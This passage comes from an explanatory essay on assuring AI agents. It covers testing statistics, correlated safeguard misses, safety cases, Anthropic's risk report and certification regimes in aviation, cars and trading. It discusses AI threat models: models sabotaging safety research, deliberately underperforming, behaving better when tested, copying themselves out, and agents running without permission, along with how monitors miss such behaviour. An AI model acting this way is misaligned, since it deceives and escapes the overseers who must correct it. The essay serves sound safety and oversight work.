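The rule also shows how little a short pilot can establish. Even if the bookshop's log matches the payment company's statement for 30 days, the two could still differ on almost one day in ten in the long run. A nightly restore like Grigorev's takes about ten months to reach 300 tests. When some tests fail, the result may not show whether the target was met. *AgentAssay* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to pass 85% of the time. After 50 trials, the lower bound on its pass rate is 78.9%, so the verdict is "inconclusive".

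The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and representative of real use. Sending the payment system the same refund 300 times is close to running a single test, because ordinary software will probably give the same answer each time. The tests should vary as real requests do, including in amount, timing and number of workers.

It also assumes that the team decided beforehand how many tests to run. If a safeguard fails 1% of the time, it has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row. But if the team starts again after each failure, it has about a 40% chance of a clean run within ten attempts, and it will get one eventually. A 30-day pilot that restarts the count after each mismatch has the same weakness, unless the staff find and repair the cause each time. They should therefore report every attempt, including the failed ones.

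*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) introduces a bound on the chance that the next run will produce a kind of failure nobody has seen before. The bound remains correct however often a team looks at the results and whenever it decides to stop. Developers can often fix or plan for a known failure, but not one they have never seen.

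The method works like a series of bets against the hypothesis that this chance is at least, say, 2%. A test with no new kind of failure increases the stake slightly, and a new kind of failure can cut it sharply. Nobody can expect to profit by betting against a true hypothesis, so a large enough gain is evidence that the chance is below 2%. The method gave tighter bounds than a standard estimator from 1953 on records of real programming agents. The basic version needs independent tests drawn from the tasks the agent will face in use. Li and colleagues extend it to tests that differ from those tasks in known ways, and to automatic judges that sometimes mislabel a failure.

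### Checks that miss the same things

Companies often rely on several imperfect checks instead of one very good one. If three checks each miss 10% of harmful actions and their misses are independent, only 0.1% of harmful actions get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

The combined miss rate is much higher if half of each check's misses share one cause. At the bookshop, an automatic check, a monitor and a clerk might all rely on the agent's description of an email's attachment. If that description is false in 5% of harmful cases, all three miss those cases. Each check also misses another 5% for its own reasons, but all three do so at once in only about 0.01% of cases. In total, all three miss about 5% of harmful cases, fifty times the rate if their misses were independent.

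Adding a fourth check that relied on the same description would leave the combined miss rate at about 5%. Replacing one of the three with a check that opens the attachment itself, and also misses 10%, would reduce the combined rate to about 0.5%.

To find shared causes, an evaluator can run the same harmful cases through all the checks and count the cases that every check misses. In Anthropic's test with 1,053 people, the tester and auto mode missed the same 110 commands, compared with about 100 if their misses had been independent. This method needs many cases, because supporting a combined miss rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases with no joint miss.

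A single fault in a shared platform can also affect many agents at once. Hsu and colleagues point out that banks now build large numbers of agents on common platforms. If a platform's standard credential gives too much access, every agent has the same fault, and an assessor who examines the agents one at a time may not notice it. They propose assessing the platform separately. If it turns out not to enforce its limits, the assessments of all the agents that depend on it become void.

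### Adversaries and the sampling assumption

The 3/*n* bound assumes that future cases will resemble the tests, but an attacker chooses cases to defeat the safeguard. If a filter misses 1% of hostile emails at random, an attacker who can try 300 independent wordings has about a 95% chance of finding one that works, and can then use that wording every time.

An attacker can also pass any finite test by behaving normally until certification, much as some cars met emissions limits only under test. Singh (2026) makes this argument in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* and concludes that assurance depends on observation and control that continue after certification. The same problem arises if the agent itself can tell a test from real work. According to *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), statistical certificates for agents hold only under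 assumptions that audits do not test, including that results carry over from the test to actual use.

Some safeguards, such as the refund limit, are less exposed to this problem. The limit compares two numbers inside the payment system, so the agent's intentions don't affect the result. Tests of the limit should therefore carry over well if every refund has to go through that system. A monitor or classifier has to judge the agent's behavior, so its miss rate depends on what the agent does. Testers should deliberately attack monitors and classifiers, as Apollo Research did with auto mode. The resulting miss rate applies to those attacks, and a more inventive attacker might evade detection more often.

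### Assurance-conditioned authorization

Evidence can also go out of date even without an adversary. If the bookshop ran a restore drill in March and moved its database to another hosting company in June, the record of the drill is still genuine but describes a system the shop no longer uses.

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a system that adjusts an agent's authority when this happens. It distinguishes valid evidence, such as an authentic test result that has not expired, from applicable evidence, whose conditions match the present system and its surroundings. A piece of evidence *e* counts at time *t* only if both are true:

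Valid(*e*, *t*) and Applicable(*e*, *X*ₜ)

Here *X*ₜ is the current state of the agent and everything around it that matters to the evidence. Claims such as "this agent can trade safely on its own" are supported by the evidence that counts. A policy converts the supported claims into permitted actions, spending limits and approval rules. The agent's owner sets a ceiling that no amount of evidence can raise. If a claim loses its support, the agent loses some authority, which new evidence can restore.

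Shajari's example is an agent that trades shares. Its owner has set a ceiling of $30,000 per order, and the policy allows up to $10,000 on the strength of tests in normal market conditions. Then the market moves outside those conditions. The model, software and credentials are the same as before, and the test results are still valid, but they no longer apply. Each time the agent's authority changes, the system gives it a new version number:

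| Market | Version | Largest order | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | $10,000 | Place live orders on its own |
| Outside the tested conditions | 2 | $1,000 | Propose simulated orders for a person to approve |
| Normal again | 3 | $10,000 | Place live orders on its own |

The version numbers stop the agent from using old approvals. Suppose the system approves an $8,000 order in a normal market with version number 1, and the order waits in a queue. If the market changes before the order leaves the queue, the current number becomes 2, and a gateway in front of the broker refuses the order because the numbers differ. The gateway still refuses the order after the market calms down, because the current number is then 3. The agent has to request a new approval.

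In Shajari's test, the gateway rejected an order with an outdated approval and made no calls to the simulated broker. The test submitted the old approval directly to the gateway rather than through an actual queue. In another test, changing a dashboard's color theme left the agent's authority unchanged, as it should. Shajari also applied a more risk-tolerant policy to the same evidence. After the market changed, that policy still allowed live trading, with a limit of $5,000. Evidence alone therefore does not determine how much authority an agent should have, and somebody has to decide how much authority each supported claim justifies.

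Shajari tested the system in one simulated domain, with a simulated broker. Shajari designed both the system and the tests, and has two patent applications pending in this area. The tests fed the market change directly into the system. A real company would first have to detect the change, and the old authority would stay in force until it did. Someone also has to list in advance which evidence depends on which conditions, and the system won't respond to a dependency missing from the list. With a real broker, an order could still go through if the authority changed just after the gateway's last check. Evidence can also be valid and applicable but misleading if the agent behaves better when it recognizes a test.

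### Reliability profiles and Soei's levels

Hsu and colleagues, several of whom work with the AI benchmarking nonprofit MLCommons, propose an Agent Reliability Profile for each agent that a financial firm deploys. The profile states how autonomous the agent is, where it works, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls surround it. Their working draft lists 55 controls, such as spending caps, sandboxes and a tested kill switch. For each control, the profile records whether it is present, how the firm has configured it, where the claim comes from, how it was validated and what the result was. These details let a reader tell whether a claim is based on a measurement or only on a manager's word.

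A profile has one of three levels of assurance. For an "asserted" profile, the firm compiles its own documents and settings without running any tests, which is at most evidence that the controls exist and are switched on. For a "validated" profile, the firm tests the agent in its own environment. For a "verified" profile, a qualified outsider runs those tests. The overall level is that of the weakest part, so thorough tests of the controls do not make up for an untested claim about human approval. Some failures block a profile however well the agent performs on average. Even a verified profile is evidence from one point in time, so each profile has an expiry date and a list of changes that void it. In the draft's two worked examples, profiles last at most a month.

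Khan and K S propose five levels of autonomy for programming agents, each with its own requirements:

| Level | What the agent may do | Some of the evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Suggest code | None |
| L1 | Edit files with a person's help | A record of which edits succeeded, and how often work comes back unchecked |
| L2 | Edit and return work without approval for each step | Proof for every claim of completion, or a flag where there is none |
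| L3 | Run several sessions and subagents that build on each other's work | Proof for at least 95% of completion claims, and a record of the exact file versions passed between sessions |
| L4 | Release code within a set policy | Independent tests of the results, a log that others can replay, and automatic withdrawal if results worsen |

The agent in their study had proof for only 42.2% of the to-do items it completed after editing, so it would fall far short of L3. An agent would lose its level automatically if its measurements crossed a threshold, for example because a new version of the model left more work unchecked. Khan and K S have not built the part that would enforce this, so their prototype only observes. It would have to distinguish passed checks from failed ones before anyone could use it to grant L2.

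A model update that could change an agent's behavior would void its reliability profile before anyone knew whether the agent had become worse. Under Soei, the agent would keep its level until its results deteriorated. Waiting for results avoids unnecessary retesting, but it is slow when failures are rare. If a safeguard's failure rate rose from 0.1% to 1%, it would have to act about 100 times, on average, before it failed once. Soei has the advantage when performance worsens for a reason not on anyone's list of changes.

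Hsu and colleagues test the controls around the agent, whereas many of Soei's measurements are of the agent's own work. Soei's levels therefore depend partly on the agent's ability and habits, so an agent that checked its edits more carefully could reach a higher level with the same safeguards.

Neither proposal has results from agents whose authority depended on it. The bookshop could still combine their rules for withdrawing authority. Whenever its payment software changed, it would suspend automatic refunds until someone repeated the test with forty simultaneous requests. It would also suspend them if the payment company's statement showed that a day's refunds had exceeded the limit.

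## Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Its main claim might be that a shop's agent may edit the order database without approval for each edit. The argument explains why the evidence, such as test results, supports that claim. A safety case also lists its assumptions, which are the conditions the argument depends on, and describes the setting, including the system's version, users and surroundings.

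A safety case must show which test results matter to its claim and what would follow if one of them were wrong. A collection of results alone doesn't show this. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classifies the parts that developers combine into a safety case. Some claims assert safety directly, some hold only within stated constraints, and some are about the system's capabilities. The evidence may come from tests, comparisons with other systems, expert judgment, or an explanation of how the model works internally.

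### From oil platforms to driverless cars

Safety cases come from industries in which a single accident can kill many people. Britain's nuclear industry used them early, and they spread to its oil industry after a fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform, killed 167 people in July 1988. The night shift had started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that operators not only follow detailed rules about equipment but also show the regulator how they had identified and controlled the major hazards on each platform. Regulations made in 1992 barred operators from running a platform until the regulator had accepted its safety case.

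Safety cases suit new technology because nobody has to write rules for every design beforehand. UL 4600, which the American safety organization Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, applies them to vehicles that drive without a person watching the road. The developer writes a safety case, and an independent assessor examines it. The standard lists hazards and common mistakes in reasoning that the developer has to consider, but it does not prescribe particular sensors or a number of test miles.

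UL 4600 also requires developers to keep checking the case once the vehicles are on the road. They choose safety performance indicators, measurements that would show a claim to be false. Suppose a developer claims that a car fails to detect a pedestrian at most once in a million encounters. If road data show a higher rate, the claim is false, even if no pedestrian was hit. Similarly, if refunds exceeded the limit on any day, the bookshop could treat its claim about refunds as having failed, even if every customer was owed the money.

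### A safety case for the bookshop's agent

Suppose the bookshop wants its agent to correct orders and stock counts without a clerk approving each edit. The owner first has to decide what "acceptably safe" means, and settles on losing no more than 15 orders and one hour of trading to any one mistake. The setting is the current model with its four tools and one database, during opening hours. The top claim is that no mistaken edit in this setting will cost the shop more than that. Four smaller claims support it:

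| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent's account can edit only orders and stock counts | The database refused every other change in a test | Nobody widens the account's permissions |
| 2. Staff notice serious damage within 20 minutes | They noticed every planted fault in time | Someone is on duty |
| 3. A good backup, at most 5 minutes old when the damage happens, survives even if the agent finds the password to the database's hosting account | A tester with that password deleted everything in a copy of the system, and the backups survived | The backups are in a separate account |
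| 4. Staff can restore a backup within an hour | A restore test took 40 minutes and recovered every order | The database stays about the same size |

The argument is partly arithmetic. When the damage happens, the last good backup is at most 5 minutes old, and the staff notice within 20 minutes. They close the shop and restore that backup, which loses at most 25 minutes of orders. At one every two minutes, that is 12 or 13, which is within the owner's limit of 15.

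Later, the shop moves its backups into the same hosting account as the live database to save a monthly fee. Claim 3 no longer holds, because an agent that found the password could now delete both. PocketOS lost its database and backups together in much the same way. Claims 1 and 2 still hold, but the top claim is no longer supported because the argument needs all four claims.

The restore test would probably still pass, since a backup restores just as well from the new account, so a shop that repeated only that test would let the agent continue. The safety case lists the separate account as an assumption of claim 3, which tells the staff that they need to repeat the deletion test. A clerk has to approve the agent's edits until the staff have moved the backups to a separate account again and repeated that test.

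This case doesn't cover refunds or emails, because restoring a backup can't undo them. They need their own claims, supported by evidence about the refund limit and whoever approves the emails.

A fuller case would also record what could prove it wrong. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a worked example for a programming agent at a company called RobotCorp. The example adds warrants, which state what a step in the argument depends on, and defeaters, which are facts that would undo a claim. In the bookshop's case, one warrant is that the staff close the shop as soon as they notice the damage. A defeater for claim 2 is that the agent might corrupt a few orders a day, too slowly for anyone to notice within 20 minutes. The owner would then have to find a better monitor or limit the claim to sudden damage.

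The RobotCorp example is an argument that the company could make the case that its agent is safe to deploy once it had put the specified controls in place and gathered satisfactory evidence. This doesn't establish that the agent is safe to deploy, but it is enough to decide whether to fund more work.

### Inability, safeguards and trustworthy behavior

The bookshop's owner could have different reasons to believe that an agent won't destroy the shop's backups. The agent may be unable to work out how. It may be able to try, but the backup account would block the command. Or it may be able to destroy them, but have behaved well enough in tests that the owner trusts it not to.

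In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) set out these three types of argument for advanced AI and a fourth for future systems, in which developers defer to AI advisers that have proved credible. They expected developers to begin with inability arguments and to need the other types as models became more powerful.

The simplest safety argument was that a model was not capable of serious harm. A developer gave the model tasks it would have to master before it could do such harm, and if it failed them badly, the developer needed few other safeguards. But this argument requires tests that are too hard for the model. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's capabilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgment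 partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. By August, Anthropic had the same difficulty. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as less confident than before in an assessment of its unreleased Model 2, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

It is already doubtful that AI agents are incapable of causing some harms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the assessment concluded that these agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a set of agents runs without people knowing.

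Developers still argue that a model is safe because it lacks certain abilities, but those abilities are now narrower. In its April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic examined whether the model could reason without leaving a readable trace, keep secrets, and act carefully and decisively. Anthropic was now asking whether the model could do harm undetected, rather than whether it could do harm at all, and undetected harm would require these abilities.

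Many arguments from safeguards therefore contain a claim about capability. In *A sketch of an AI control safety case*, Korbak, Clymer and colleagues (2025) argued that a hypothetical agent working inside an AI company would not leak sensitive data. The main evidence would come from a test in which a team builds models that try to leak data past the company's controls. The argument depends on three claims: that the team got the best attempts it could from the model, that the controls work at least as well in real use as in the test, and that the company extrapolates cautiously from the results. A more capable model could undermine the first claim even if the controls stayed the same. A simple control such as the bookshop's refund limit is less exposed to this problem.

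Arguments from trustworthy behavior have a different weakness, because a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. In its review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) gave this as a reason to doubt that Anthropic's behavioral tests were sensitive enough. METR also knew of minor misbehavior that those tests had not caught. In an earlier review of the pilot report on Claude Opus 4, METR (2025) wrote that the model could in theory be reasoning in "instinctual" harmful ways that the tests would not reveal, although it considered this unlikely.

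### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, is one of the most detailed attempts to argue that a company's own agents are safe enough. The 186-page report describes the situation on July 15 and covers threats from misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The part on misalignment is the closest to a safety case. It focuses mainly on agents that Anthropic uses internally, which might, for example, sabotage safety research or leave hidden flaws in code.

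Anthropic calls a model's computation misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it clearly objectionable, and if it could affect what the model does. Misalignment is "pervasive" if it occurs across a broad range of inputs. It is "context-dependent" if it appears only in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. For each type, Anthropic breaks down the risk as follows:

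Risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

Eight numbered claims then argue that the total is low. The last column of the table gives the main type of argument behind each:

| Claim | What it is about | Anthropic's assessment | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models have strong abilities to act covertly | Unlikely | Inability |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment | Low | Behavior |
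| 3 | Severe pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about | Very unlikely | Behavior |
| 4 | Expected harm from severe context-dependent misalignment that it doesn't know about | Low | Behavior and inability |
| 5 | Mitigation of catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely | Safeguards |
| 6 | Mitigation of catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely | Safeguards |
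| 7 | The list of threats | Sufficient | Scope |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that someone creates on purpose | Low | Scope |

Much of the argument depends on Claim 1. If a model could hide its misbehavior, the fact that Anthropic has seen nothing severe would be weaker evidence for Claims 3 and 4, and monitoring would do less to support Claims 5 and 6. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic acknowledges many other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. He also doubts that Anthropic would notice misbehavior as reliably as it assumes, because Anthropic only discovered that its models had broken into real websites during tests when it reviewed old records after OpenAI's incident.

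Claim 6 is the weakest of the safeguard claims, and thezvi rejects it. If pervasive misalignment existed and Anthropic didn't know about it, Anthropic's detection would already have failed, so there would be less reason to expect the same detection to limit the harm. Anthropic partly allows for this by saying "somewhat likely".

### Reversible and irreversible threats

Anthropic divides Claim 5 partly by whether the harm is reversible. For most reversible threats from internal use, it argues that a model would have to make many attempts to cause a catastrophe, that many of these would happen where monitors operate, that the monitors would probably catch at least one, and that the company could then limit the harm. A separate part of the claim covers models that deliberately do slightly worse work across many tasks, which is harder to recognize.

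If a monitor catches only 10% of harmful attempts and its misses are independent, it has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of catching at least one of 20 attempts. A mediocre monitor can therefore support an argument about reversible harm that builds up over many attempts, provided that its misses don't share a cause.

That reasoning is much weaker for irreversible harm, because one success may be enough. Anthropic narrows the irreversible threats from internal use mainly to two: a model copying itself to computers outside the company's control, and a group of agents continuing to run inside the company without permission. It argues that its staff would probably detect and stop either one before it caused a catastrophe. The reversible and irreversible threats get the same rating, "likely to be mitigated", although the argument for the irreversible ones can't rely on repeated attempts in the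 same way. thezvi isn't convinced that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from copying itself out.

### How close it comes to a full safety case

The misalignment part of the *Risk Report* has most of the components of a safety case. It defines its terms, names the models and the date it covers, divides its main claim into smaller ones, and gives evidence for each. It also states four limitations. Models may have stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believes. Their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they grow. They may recognize tests more often than Anthropic thinks. Context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

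In its risk reports, Anthropic does not argue that its models meet a level of safety set beforehand. It chose the name "risk report" for its October 2025 pilot partly to avoid implying this. An oil company in the North Sea has to satisfy a regulator before it starts work, whereas Anthropic rates its own risk.

The ratings are also hard to check because the confidence terms have no agreed numbers. One reader might take "unlikely" misalignment to mean a 5% chance and "likely to be mitigated" to mean that 10% of the harm remains, which multiply to 0.5%. Another reader might take the same terms to mean 20% and 30%, which multiply to 6%, twelve times as much.

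Anthropic raised its rating of overall misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", which suggests that the new rating also reflects doubts about whether those arguments are complete. A safety case should allow for such doubts, but readers can't calculate how much they affected the rating.

### The Nimrod Review and Leveson's objection

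In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had handed over its work with about 40% of the hazards still "open" and that the finished case wrongly treated the relevant fire risk as tolerable. The people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for some 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork.

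Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the safety case format encourages confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and discount evidence that it isn't. Making the document longer doesn't fix this. Leveson recommended that engineers try to show how the system could be unsafe. She also noted that little evidence showed safety cases work better than other approaches.

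Anthropic's report begins with possible harms, listing eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. But thezvi objects that this tells us little about harms outside the list, because Anthropic designed its defenses with those eight in mind.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases" and make them shorter and easier to understand. Defenders of safety cases add that outsiders should challenge each case, its authors should record their doubts, and companies should update it when the system changes.

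### Outside reviews, recorded doubts and updates

Independent review has found faults in Anthropic's arguments. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February risk report about automated research and found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". The survey was also too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the overall risk. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, but agreed with that conclusion because of other evidence, some of which had appeared since the model's release.

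METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) responded similarly to the August report. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic sets that threshold at the point where automation doubles the pace of AI progress, and had judged that its models were still below it. A company can therefore misjudge when its own rules call for stronger safeguards even if it is right that a catastrophe is unlikely.

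These reviews depended on what Anthropic let the reviewers see. For the November review, METR had extensive non-public data. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A reviewer who sees only the argument can find gaps in the reasoning but can't check whether a monitor was switched on. Anthropic also included a review by Claude, which is only weakly independent when the case is about Claude models.

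An outside reviewer doesn't guarantee a sound safety case either. Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod's outside reviewer, the defense company QinetiQ, had endorsed BAE's work without reading the reports.

Recorded doubts are useful only if they can change the conclusion. thezvi complains that Anthropic several times concedes an objection but keeps the same conclusion. The RobotCorp example partly avoids this by attaching each defeater to the claim it could undo. Readers can then see which claims would be weakened if the doubt proved correct, which is harder when a report lists its limitations at the end.

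Updates to a safety case can come too late. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations with Anthropic's models for eleven months. Anthropic disclosed the failure in August. It also revised its February verdict from "very low" risk to "low". The filters worked elsewhere, so testing the filters themselves would not have revealed the problem. A daily count of conversations that bypassed them, used as a safety performance indicator, could have exposed it on the first day.

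## Certificates and licences

Anthropic writes its own risk reports and decides for itself what to do about them. In several older industries, a regulator sets the conditions, and a company gets wider permission only if it has particular equipment or controls in place. The permission may be a licence, which makes an activity legal, and it may depend on a certificate, which is an assessor's statement that a system met specific requirements. A certificate is usually valid for a limited time.

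Airlines, carmakers and stockbrokers work under rules of this kind, but the rules differ in who checks the equipment, what the checker measures, and how a company can lose its permission.

### Twin-engine airliners

If one engine of a twin-engine airliner fails over the ocean, the crew has to reach an airport on the remaining engine. Since 1953, US rules have by default kept these aircraft within 60 minutes of an adequate airport, measured at their one-engine speed in still air. An airline that wants to fly farther needs an approval called ETOPS, for "extended operations". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, began to allow 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988 as engines became more reliable. According to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008), airlines can also apply for 240 minutes in particular regions and for more than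 240 minutes between particular pairs of cities.

The FAA first approves a combination of aircraft and engine, and then separately approves each airline that wants to use it. The main measurement is how often engines shut down in flight, averaged over 12 months. One route to approval requires 250,000 engine-hours of service worldwide and a low enough shutdown rate, which the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* sets out in its design rules. After approval, each airline tracks the rate in its own fleet and has to investigate if it rises too high:

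| Time from an airport | Highest worldwide rate for approval | Airline must investigate above |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours | 0.05 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| More than 180 minutes | 0.01 | 0.02 |

A rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours is one shutdown in 50,000 engine-hours. On a ten-hour flight with two engines, the chance of a shutdown is about 1 in 2,500. If the aircraft then flies for three hours on the other engine, the chance that that engine also shuts down is about 1 in 17,000. If the shutdowns were independent, both would happen on about one flight in 42 million.

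A mechanic who makes the same mistake on both engines makes a double failure far more likely, so the FAA tells airlines to avoid working on both engines during the same visit. When they can't avoid it, they must use two mechanics or have a second qualified person supervise, and then check the work before the aircraft flies far from an airport.

Approval requires more than reliable engines. The aircraft needs at least three independent sources of electrical power, and its cargo fire suppression must last at least 15 minutes longer than the longest diversion. The airline needs suitable airports along the route and enough fuel to reach one after a loss of cabin pressure. FAA inspectors also watch validation flights on the proposed routes. The airline must show, in flight or in a simulation, that its crew can cope with losing an engine and the normal electrical supply.

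An airline does not automatically lose its permission if its shutdown rate is high, but it must report what it has found within 30 days. In a small fleet, a single shutdown can push the rate over the threshold, and the cause may be a design fault that the airline could not have prevented. If the airline's own maintenance or operations are at fault, the FAA can reduce the distance it may fly from an airport.

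For decades, US rules gave more freedom to aircraft with more engines, although an extra engine does not put out a fire or restore cabin pressure. Between 1980 and 2000, one manufacturer's aircraft lost cabin pressure at cruising altitude 73 times, 33 of them on aircraft with more than two engines. The FAA has since applied many of the ETOPS requirements to three- and four-engine passenger aircraft that fly more than 180 minutes from an airport. An agent's capability is a similarly incomplete basis for permission, because a better model may make fewer mistakes but does not give the bookshop a working backup.

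### Automated lane-keeping

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that can steer, accelerate and brake within a lane for long periods without the driver's input. It has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 157*. Drivers may use the system only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the system's speed limit from 60 km/h to 130 km/h.

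When the system encounters something it can't handle, such as missing lane markings, it prompts the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, or if there is a severe failure, the car carries out a "minimum risk maneuver", which can include stopping. The car must also have a data recorder that lets investigators reconstruct the interactions between the system and the driver, including whether the system prompted the driver to take over before a crash.

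To get approval, the carmaker submits its design documents and a sample car to a testing organization. The testers examine the safety design and try the car on a track and on public roads. They check, among other things, that it avoids reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. A national authority then grants the approval and can later withdraw it. Other countries that apply the regulation recognize the approval. The carmaker gives the approved software an identification number so an inspector can tell which version the approval covers.

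The car also continuously checks for faults and monitors its sensors' range, and it lowers its top speed when conditions such as heavy rain shorten that range. Shajari's proposal would similarly reduce an agent's authority when the evidence supporting that authority no longer applies.

On June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles, which have no driver to take over. It requires manufacturers to present a safety case and run a safety management system, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Session reports collected by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, describe an emphasis on both requirements and on monitoring vehicles in service. This emphasis makes sense because no set of track tests could cover everything a vehicle may meet on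 the road.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A broker's computers can send thousands of orders to a stock exchange before anyone notices a mistake. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the Market Access Rule, formally Rule 15c3-5, for brokers with direct access to an exchange. Their systems must check each order before it reaches the market and block it if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if it looks like an error because of its price or size or because it repeats earlier orders. The broker generally has to control these checks itself, so customers can't switch them off.

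Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, was subject to the rule in 2012 but did not have adequate checks. According to the SEC, a technician installed new order-routing software on seven of Knight's eight servers in late July but missed the eighth, which still contained old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. On August 1, incoming orders activated the old code. It should have stopped once it had filled a customer's order, but years earlier Knight had moved the function that kept count and had not retested the code, so the server kept sending orders.

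In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. The company ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but Knight had not set them up as alerts and nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which made things worse.

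The account that received the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million. Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order, so the positions grew to more than 3,000 times the limit. If they grew at a steady pace, they increased by almost $150 million a minute, and a working limit of $50 million would have stopped the trading after about 20 seconds.

Under the Market Access Rule, a broker verifies its own controls. It must review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply. Regulators do not approve the controls in advance, but they can inspect them and fine or suspend the broker afterward. Knight paid $12 million in 2013, in the SEC's first case under the rule. The SEC also found that the chief executive's 2012 certificate stated only that Knight had processes for complying, not that its controls complied.

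Even a properly worded certificate might not have helped, because the faulty installation happened only days before the loss and a yearly review could easily have missed it. A limit that blocked orders would have worked whichever version of the software was running.

### What carries over to agents

These rules were practical partly because the equipment changes slowly. An engine type can stay in service for decades, while an AI company may replace a model within months and change its tools and instructions in between. Agents do seem to have an advantage in how quickly they gain experience, since ten thousand copies running continuously would reach the FAA's 250,000 hours in 25 hours.

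Hours logged by copies of an AI agent would be much weaker evidence than engine-hours. The copies share one model and may all make the same mistake in the same situation. Most of the hours would be spent on routine work that never required a safeguard to act. An agent's mistake may also go unnoticed for weeks, whereas a crew knows when an engine has stopped. Unlike an engine, an agent may behave better because it is being tested.

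Open-ended tasks are even harder to certify. Lane-keeping approval covers a well-defined activity on a restricted type of road, but an agent with a web browser and a command line could do almost anything a person can do at a computer, so a tester can't list the situations it will meet. One remedy is to narrow the permission. The bookshop could certify its agent to "refund existing orders, up to $2,000 a day", which a tester could examine as thoroughly as a lane-keeping system. For broader work, the assessor could examine how the company tests and monitors each new version, as under the new rules for driverless vehicles. ETOPS has a similar option. Most airlines approved since the early years have qualified by showing that their maintenance and flight procedures work, without first building up experience with the particular aircraft.

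Whether a certificate still holds after a change of model also depends on which part of the system it covers. A test of the bookshop's refund limit remains good evidence because the limit is enforced outside the model. But a certificate stating that the agent asks before deleting anything may no longer hold, since the new model might not ask. Permission that depends on simple controls outside the model is therefore easier to keep up to date.

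### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose certificates that mostly cover an agent's behavior. Each would state the highest of their five autonomy levels, from operator to observer, at which an agent may run with a particular model, prompts and tools in a particular environment. They suggest that a third party issue the certificates, such as a government body like the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit like METR, or a company.

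The developer would give the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent operates at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The issuer would run its own private tests and then either grant the certificate or ask for changes. A change to the agent or its environment could invalidate the certificate. For example, an agent that gains a tool for editing databases may need to ask for approval in situations that never arose before. The developer would then have to apply again, though the issuer could handle minor updates faster.

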